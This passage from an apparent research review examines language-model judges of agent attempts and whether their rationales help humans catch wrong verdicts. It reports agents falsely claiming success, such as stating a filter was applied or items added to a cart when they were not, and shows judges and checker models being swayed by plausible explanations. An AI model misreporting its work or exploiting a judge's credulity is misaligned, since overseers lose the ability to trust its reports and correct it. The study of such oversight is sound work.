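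This problem is worse for longer attempts. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop work, the median attempt has 121 steps. The 4-billion-parameter judge in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) was trained on inputs of at most 5,120 tokens. Fitting a 121-step attempt into that length would leave about 42 tokens per step, enough for an action such as "take candle 3 from countertop 1" but not for much of what was in the room.

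Showing a judge more steps in less detail can make it less accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini screenshots of a phone agent's attempt at a task, either 16 at a quarter of the original resolution or 192 at one sixty-fourth, for about the same cost. Its accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192.

### Judges that believe the agent

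The first large test of such judges was *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,302 attempts by four language-model agents at tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. Six experts judged whether each attempt succeeded, whether it had unwanted side effects and whether the agent kept repeating actions without making progress. For the subset of attempts that two experts labelled, they agreed on whether the attempt succeeded 89.3% of the time.

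The table shows how well five judges and the original benchmarks' hand-written rules identified successful attempts. The judges read the agent's actions, its reasoning, and a text version of the final page.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 67.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 86.1 |
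| Hand-written rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |

At least 30% of the attempts that each model approved had failed. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent fine-tuned on such approvals would learn to produce incorrect attempts. The rules approved fewer failed attempts but rejected many successful ones, such as a full sentence that contained the right answer.

The researchers also read through a GPT-4o judge's mistakes. The table summarises four of them.

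| What the agent did | What the judge concluded | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an item in the first row and described it as the one in the second row | It reached the right page | The screenshot |
| Failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded | It applied the filter | The page after the attempts |
| Put a cereal in the cart when asked to buy it | It purchased the cereal | The list of actions, which has no checkout |
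| Found a travel time, then reported that the task was impossible | Its actions all served the task | The agent's last action |

In the first two cases, the judge's rationale repeated a false claim from the agent's reasoning as fact. A reviewer who read both could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. In the travel-time case, the rationale was right that the answer had appeared on screen but omitted that the agent never gave it to the user.

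Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge isn't clearly an improvement. When Wang, Gu and colleagues gave judges the reasoning as well as three phone screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8% and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's stayed at 83.8%. The judge's prompt in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* includes the agent's account, with an instruction not to treat claims of success as evidence.

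Side effects are especially hard to spot. When GPT-4o mini reported one in AgentRewardBench, it was right about 7% of the time. Subramanian tested newer judges on 292 of the attempts, and those that generate text reached an F1 of 27% to 34% for side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for repetitive behaviour. A 4-billion-parameter decision model also detected repetition well, but it never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it would report none at the usual threshold of 0.5. Recognising a side effect is harder than finding repetition in a list of actions because it requires working out what the user would not have wanted.

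### Newer verdicts, and one test of the reasons

Accuracy has improved since then on some kinds of task. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and judging method on 931 attempts at phone tasks and measured accuracies from 76% to 91%. Some mistakes were shared by nearly all methods, and their type depended on the model. For the Qwen judges, 71 of 78 shared mistakes were false approvals, mostly of attempts that were half finished or that ignored a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. For GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were false rejections, often because the judge relied on the final screen and missed an earlier success.

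AgentHorizon has harder cases. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, and the researchers then swapped the instructions, so each failure is a competent attempt at a slightly different task. For example, a logo might have a pentagon where the user asked for a triangle. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the record, averaged 80.9% over correct and incorrect attempts in the difficult part of the benchmark.

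Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, is the only small judge in that comparison. It accepted 91.2% of the correct attempts but rejected only 49.5% of the incorrect ones. If half of an agent's attempts were correct, about 64% of this judge's approvals would be right. If only a quarter were correct, as could happen early in training, the figure would fall to about 38%. Both estimates apply to difficult near misses, but the judge averaged 91.9% on the easier part.

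A strict judge can avoid false approvals. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra check desktop tasks against a list of requirements. People agreed with all 15 of its approvals, but it did not approve five of the 20 tasks that people passed. With only 15 approvals, its true precision could be as low as about 80%.

These studies provide little evidence about whether the reasons were right. The AgentHorizon judges wrote one to three sentences of reasoning, but Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues scored only the verdict and the type of mistake the judge named. GPT-5.5 named the right type for 78% of attempts that missed the main goal and for 24% of those with a bad side effect.

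In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had large open models look for errors in each step taken by customer-service and coding agents. Data scientists then rated every criticism as right, as pointing to a real error with a poor explanation, or as a false alarm. They agreed with the best judge on about 88% of error locations and 65% of explanations. If both figures are shares of all its criticisms, about 23% pointed to a real error but explained it badly.

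The judges had to assess each step without knowing what came next, while the annotators could read the whole attempt. In one coding task, a judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step. Pisupati and colleagues had people rate only the criticisms, because checking the approved steps would have meant judging them from scratch. People therefore did not check the approved steps, which are the ones that matter for imitation learning.

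### Web-Shepherd's checklists

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters to assess a web agent's actions one at a time. The judge first turns the instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. For the cereal task, the list might be to open the right category, sort by price, find a box with a character on it, and complete the purchase.

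At each step, the judge reads the checklist, the current page and the proposed action. It writes feedback and then marks each of the *L* items "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities of these marks:

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

Suppose the agent has put the right cereal in the cart, so the first three items are certainly done. If the judge gives the purchase a probability of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "In Progress", that item contributes 0.5 and the score is 3.5/4, or 0.875. GPT-4o's single verdict on the whole attempt did not reflect the missing purchase, but here the purchase has its own line that a reviewer can look up.

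The judge writes five versions of the feedback and averages their scores, so a single version shows only part of what produced the score.

For training data, people wrote 851 web tasks and recorded how to complete them. GPT-4o wrote the checklists. Other models proposed alternatives to each recorded action, and rules removed those that might also have worked. This left 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 chosen ones, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't guarantee every rejected action was wrong. The student learned to reproduce the feedback and the marks as one text, with the same word-by-word loss used to train the Prometheus judges.

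In the main test, a judge had to give the expert's action a higher score than four others. The table shows the percentage of steps and of whole tasks that each judge got right, on 121 tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website. Random guessing would get 20% of steps right.

| Judge | Steps, checklist supplied | Whole tasks, checklist supplied | Steps, own checklist | Whole tasks, own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
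| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 11.6 | 36.9 | 4.1 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 79.1 | 47.1 | 75.3 | 39.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 85.9 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 43.8 |

The small judges did far better than GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter judge lost most of its lead over the smaller one when it had to write its own checklist. A wrong checklist can mislead both the judge and the reviewer. Two common errors were including an impossible step, such as filtering on a website that has no filter, and giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later.

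Picking the best of five actions is easier than deciding whether one action deserves approval. A language model had also added reasons to the expert actions afterwards, and a trained judge might have learned to recognise the style of those reasons. But the 8-billion-parameter judge also helped in live use, where all the options came from the same agent. A GPT-4o mini agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one the judge scored highest, which raised the agent's success rate on 165 tasks from 23.6% to 34.6%.

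Kim, Chae and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter judge gave much less accurate scores when trained without written feedback, so learning to write feedback improved the verdicts. They also let the agent revise its action after reading the feedback whenever the score had dropped. This raised the success rate to 26.7% with the smaller judge and 27.9% with the larger, or five and seven more tasks out of 165.

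Those gains might come only from having a second attempt, since the comparison was with an agent that never revised. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that revises after being told only that its score had fallen. Neither test measures whether the feedback was true, because being told to try something else could help an agent even if the stated reason was wrong.

### How a wrong approval spreads

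Suppose the agent, while looking for candles, often comes to a countertop with a bar of soap on it. It takes the soap on 10% of these visits and correctly moves on to the next shelf on the other 90%. The judge approves every action that begins with "take" but only half of the moves.

Out of 1,000 visits, the judge approves 100 soap-takings and 450 moves. A policy that copies these actions in proportion will take the soap on 100 of every 550 visits, or 18%. After another round of judging and training the figure is 31%, and after a third it is 47%. If *p* is the share of visits on which the policy makes the mistake, the share *p*′ after one round follows from:

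$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a_{\text{wrong}}}{a_{\text{right}}}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *a* is the judge's approval rate for the wrong and the right action. The mistake spreads whenever the judge approves the wrong action more often than the right one. If the judge approved both equally often, *p* would stay at 10%.

The agent takes the soap more often in each round, and the judge approves it every time. Someone who checked the judge's approvals in this situation would find 18% of them wrong in the first round and 47% two rounds later, although the judge had not changed. Judges can also lose accuracy when a policy reaches unfamiliar situations, but that is a separate problem. In practice, expert demonstrations would slow the spread of this mistake, and the 2024 method kept them in the training set and used only two rounds of adaptation.

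Wang, Gu and colleagues measured how judging errors affected a 7-billion-parameter phone agent trained with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, wrongly rejecting a good attempt also makes the agent less likely to repeat it. The table gives each reward source's accuracy and precision, where the comparison includes them, and the agent's best success rate on the easy tasks it trained on.

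| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Precision | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 94.6 | n/a | 54.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | n/a | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 88.8 | 80.2 | 39.9 |

A few points of judge accuracy made a large difference to the trained agent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen made more false approvals and the agent trained with it was weaker. Wang and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

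### What a reader would need to know

A reviewer who finds "Yes. The player takes the soap" can delete that example, but the other 99 stay in the training set. A faithful rationale would show that the judge would have approved taking any object, which could help stop the error from spreading.

Rationales could also help without being faithful if the judge had to fill in specific fields, such as the object the agent took and the words of the instruction that call for it. Software could then compare the two fields across every approval and find all 100 cases where the agent took soap. For an action that prepares for a later step, the judge could name that step, such as putting a candle in drawer 1, and software could check whether the agent carried it out.

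The soap spread partly because the judge rejected half of the correct moves to the next shelf, so a reviewer who read only the approvals would still miss part of the problem. The reviewer would also need reasons for those rejections, but the 2024 student was probably not trained to explain rejections.

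## Do rationales help people catch wrong verdicts?

Reading rationales can improve an agent's training data only if the readers reject wrong approvals more often than right ones. Let *e* be the share of approved steps that are wrong, *d* the share of these that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of good steps that they reject by mistake. The share of wrong steps left after the review is then:

$$e' = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

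A reasonable value for *e* is 0.22, the error rate of GPT-4's approvals in the 2024 manual check on ScienceWorld. The table uses this rate for 20,000 approved steps. The number of steps, the values of *d*, and the *f* of 0.05 are assumptions.

| Share of wrong steps caught (*d*) | Wrong steps left | Good steps left | Wrong share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,400 | 14,820 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 3,520 | 14,820 | 19% |
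| 0.5 | 2,200 | 14,820 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 880 | 14,820 | 6% |

Reviewers who catch no errors but still discard 780 good steps make the data slightly worse. Review breaks even when *d* equals *f*. If a reviewer accepts everything that comes with a fluent explanation, both *d* and *f* are zero and the data stays the same.

At an assumed 20 seconds per step, the review takes about 111 hours. Rationales could help by raising *d*, lowering *f*, or saving time.

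### People tend to follow wrong explanations

People can become more accurate with help from an AI system that explains its answers, even if they catch none of its errors, because they can simply accept answers that are usually right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem with early studies that seemed to show explanations make people more accurate. In one of those studies, people recognised deceptive reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from a system that explained its answers. The system alone was right 87% of the time, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer.

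Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people a real chance to improve on the AI. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

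People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A feedback model already calculates a probability for "Yes", so showing reviewers that number would take almost no extra work.

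Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured the two effects separately. They had 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judge whether claims about Wikipedia topics were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from that period, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, so its error rate was the same as the assumed rate of 0.22.

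The table shows the participants' accuracy in percent. The last column applies the review formula, treating each participant as a reviewer who rejects GPT-3.5's verdict when they disagree with it.

| What participants received | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Wrong verdicts left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 | 14 |
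| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87 | 35 | 17 |
| The explanation and the passages | 87 | 43 | 16 |
| One argument for the claim and one against it | 73 | 56 | 15 |

People who read only the explanation caught about a third of the wrong verdicts, fewer than they would have caught by guessing. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model. Those who read the passages caught just over half, but they also rejected more correct verdicts. The differences in the last column are small, and with 16 people per group they are rough estimates.

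The explanation's clear advantage was speed. Participants took about 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But a minute is three times the assumed 20 seconds, and at that rate reviewing 20,000 steps would take more than 330 hours.

When participants correctly rejected an explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions may be less common in small judges' rationales, as Mikhailov and colleagues' readers noticed them in only 1.8% of judges' rationales.

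Seeing arguments for both sides made people less willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. Participants mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, and GPT-3.5 could invent a fact to support either one. A feedback model that argued both for and against each approval might likewise raise *d*, but it would probably raise *f* too.

### Rationales from a model as small as the 2024 student

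In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) included rationales from T5-Large, a model from the same family as the 2024 student and the same size (770 million parameters). Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model's rationale, and answered again. The majority answer decided the result.

The table gives percentages of rationales for yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance.

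| Model | Wrong before, right after | Wrong after | Right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 770 million | 15 | 44 | 41 |
| T5-3B, 3 billion | 18 | 35 | 47 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20 | 26 | 54 |

Joshi and colleagues call many of the rationales in the middle column misleading, but that column also includes questions that people had already got wrong before reading the rationales. The table therefore doesn't show whether the rationales helped overall. In the same table, people were right about 56% of the time after reading T5-Large's rationales, while T5-Large itself was right 67% of the time, so its answers alone would have been more useful to people than its rationales.

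A model's accuracy on a question was also almost unrelated to whether its rationale helped people with that question. Incorrect rationales could still help. One said that the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s, began in the late 1600s, but it counted as useful because people switched to the right answer after reading it.

These participants often lacked the knowledge to check what they read. A reviewer of the candle judge can check its explanation against the log, but may not do so. Si and colleagues' participants who had both the passages and the explanation caught fewer errors than those who had only the passages, although that difference could be due to chance.

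### People reviewing an agent's work

The most relevant recent evidence is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and writes a running account of its steps.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been added to a shopping cart, although the agent had added only two. ALFWorld logs are safer in this respect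 because the simulator, not the agent, reports the result of each action.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of a finished attempt. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A rationale such as "The player correctly takes the candle" could give the same false reassurance, since it describes a sensible step without showing that the task still needs it.

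In the third study, the researchers compared the full record of the attempt with the same record plus the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged eight answers from an agent based on GPT-5, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The difference came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

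Participants did find errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgment, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Both results have wide confidence intervals. Participants may have been more confident because the researchers had filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a green check mark appeared beside any requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met.

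These people spent nearly four minutes per answer and could use a web browser to check it, and they caught 54% of the errors. So the assumed *d* of 0.5 may be optimistic for someone who spends 20 seconds on a sentence, even though a single household action is easier to judge than a long web search.

Two other studies from 2026 found benefits from better records. In one, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with a spreadsheet agent that offered explanations and ways to explore alternatives, compared with 1.75 with an ordinary agent. Their success rates were similar, at 53% and 50%.

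*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a view of the agent's workflow. People using the workflow view recalled more of the agent's main steps. The workflow view helped more clearly with errors visible in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent mistook a fictional place on a CV for a real European location, and a clear layout of steps does little to expose that kind of false belief.

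### Making verdicts cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only when they make an answer easier to verify, which fits most of these results. They support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanations gave people no practical way to check the AI's answer, and people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations did allow checking, and people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other three, the combination also did better, but it did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public, so the pattern is suggestive but not an independent test.

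The argument implies that even a judge with many wrong verdicts could be useful if reviewers could quickly tell which ones were right. For example, suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer it gives. The person accepts those answers and classifies the other images alone, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

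For the candle judge, "At step 28, candle 3 is on countertop 1" is easier to check than "good progress" because a reviewer can look it up. But it establishes only where the candle was. To confirm that the drawer doesn't already hold two candles, the reviewer might have to read every earlier step, unless the rationale cites the one where the agent opened the drawer.

Searches are harder to justify. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, because the reader needs to compare it with the other two routes. Similarly, if an agent looks for candles on a shelf, a rationale might have to explain why the shelf was a better choice than the countertop.

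A faulty rationale is also a problem when the verdict is right. If the judge cites the wrong countertop, the reviewer may discard a good action, which raises *f*. A more careful reviewer will judge the action from scratch, so the rationale saves no time.

Critiques have an advantage here because they point the reader to a possible fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques from language models helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found a similar benefit for people reviewing code, although the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Both studies used models that were large for their time. Unlike these critiques, the published rationales from the 2024 feedback model argue for accepting an action.

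### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers can estimate how many approvals are wrong by checking a random sample. Checking 300 steps against the log, at an assumed one minute each, takes five hours. If 66 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate of the whole set is about 18% to 27%. The interval is nearly the same whether the set contains 20,000 steps or 200,000.

If none of the 300 is wrong, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a set with 1% errors would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time:

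$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The sample can still miss rare errors. If one kind of mistake affects 100 of the 20,000 steps, there is a 22% chance that the sample won't include it.

These calculations assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only a share *d* and wrongly reject a share *f*, the share they mark as wrong is:

$$m = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

With a true error rate of 22%, a *d* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.05, the auditors would mark about 15% of the steps as wrong. If persuasive rationales lowered *d* to 0.2, they would mark only about 8%, which would make the data look much cleaner than they were.

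The formula can be turned around to correct the estimate:

$$e = \frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

To use it, a developer has to measure *d* and *f*, for instance by mixing in steps whose correct verdicts are known. If auditors catch 50 of 100 planted errors, *d* is probably between 0.4 and 0.6. It would also help if auditors judged each step before reading its rationale, because Fok and Weld note that people who get an explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to it.

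Auditing a separate sample for each kind of action can show which kinds have the most errors, though it doesn't remove the errors outside the samples. If most approvals of "take" are right and half the approvals of "open" are wrong, the developer can discard or recheck the "open" steps as a group. The estimates apply only to the current policy, so each round of adaptation needs a new audit.

### Using a second model as the checker

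A second model could check every approval, but it can be as easily swayed by a good explanation as a person. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. The judges received 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, first without an explanation and then with one that supported the answer. The image, question and answer stayed the same.

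The table gives the percentage of answers that selected judges rejected. For a checker, the rejection rate for wrong answers corresponds to *d*, and the rate for right answers corresponds to *f*.

| Judge | Wrong answers: no explanation | Wrong answers: with explanation | Right answers: no explanation | Right answers: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 66.7 | 27.1 | 60.7 | 23.8 |
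| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 55.4 | 38.5 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 41.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.6 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 46.9 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

If the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model checked a set in which 22% of approvals were wrong, it would leave about 17% wrong without explanations and 21% with them, so the explanations would make it almost useless as a filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro would leave 11% wrong without explanations and 9% with them.

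Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept them. In the terms used here, the two measures are:

$$\text{discriminability} = z(d) - z(f), \qquad \text{criterion} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(d)+z(f)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower criterion means that the judge accepts more answers, both right and wrong. On average, ordinary explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 but did not clearly change discriminability, the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The increase in accepted wrong answers was hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because the judges also accepted more right answers.

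Plain explanations had about the same effect on average as arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques. But the content did matter, since generic text made the judges slightly stricter and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter.

Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied by model. With persuasive explanations, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rejected wrong answers 22.7 points more often, while the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model rejected them 1.0 point less often. Asking judges to answer the question themselves first also helped, but less on average.

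The experiment used images and explanations of answers, so the size of the effect may differ for text logs and rationales of verdicts. It still suggests that a checking model should first judge the action in a separate session, without seeing the rationale. People could then examine the cases where the checking model and the original judge disagree. Verdicts they agree on could still be wrong, since different judges can make the same mistakes.

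A checker can also be asked a narrower question about the rationale, such as whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision. One model in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* answered this question well.

### Judges written as programs

Another option is to use a judge whose workings people can read, instead of a free-text rationale. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced PAJAMA, a system in which a language model writes programs that do the judging. *Codifying the Judge* by Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) gives a fuller account.

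Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs based on ten rubrics, such as logical coherence. Each program scores two answers to the same question and votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are too close. A set of 500 examples with known preferences determines the cutoff for abstaining and which programs to keep. Fewer than twenty remain, and a statistical model combines their votes, giving more weight to programs it estimates to be more accurate.

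The programs chose the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, averaged over five datasets. They were about as accurate as a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 85.7%. Writing the programs cost about $7, while labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost about $364.

A program's code produces its vote, so the code is a faithful account of that vote, but the program may still measure the wrong thing. One example program assesses coherence partly by comparing the words used in different parts of an answer, with weights that the language model chose. A reader can follow every line and still doubt that this measures coherence.

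People or software can also correct the code. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent edit the programs to reduce known biases, for example by removing bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists. After the edits, adding rich formatting to an answer changed 14% of verdicts, down from 23%. But the answer with added formatting won 53% of the time, up from 49%, so the edits did not remove the bias.

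Passing uncertain cases to a language model makes the system more accurate but less transparent. With most small language models, accuracy peaked when the model handled 32% to 42% of the cases, and those verdicts no longer come with readable steps showing how they were reached.

A program for the candle task could check whether the instruction names the object the agent takes, and whether enough of those objects are already in the drawer. ALFWorld's fixed commands would make this fairly easy. If the program instead approved every action that begins with "take", a reviewer could find that line, correct it, and run the program again on all 20,000 steps. A rule for whether an unexplored shelf is worth a visit would be harder to write.

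Huang and colleagues tested their programs on pairs of text answers, not on agents' actions. None of their main experiments measured whether people could find faults by reading the code.
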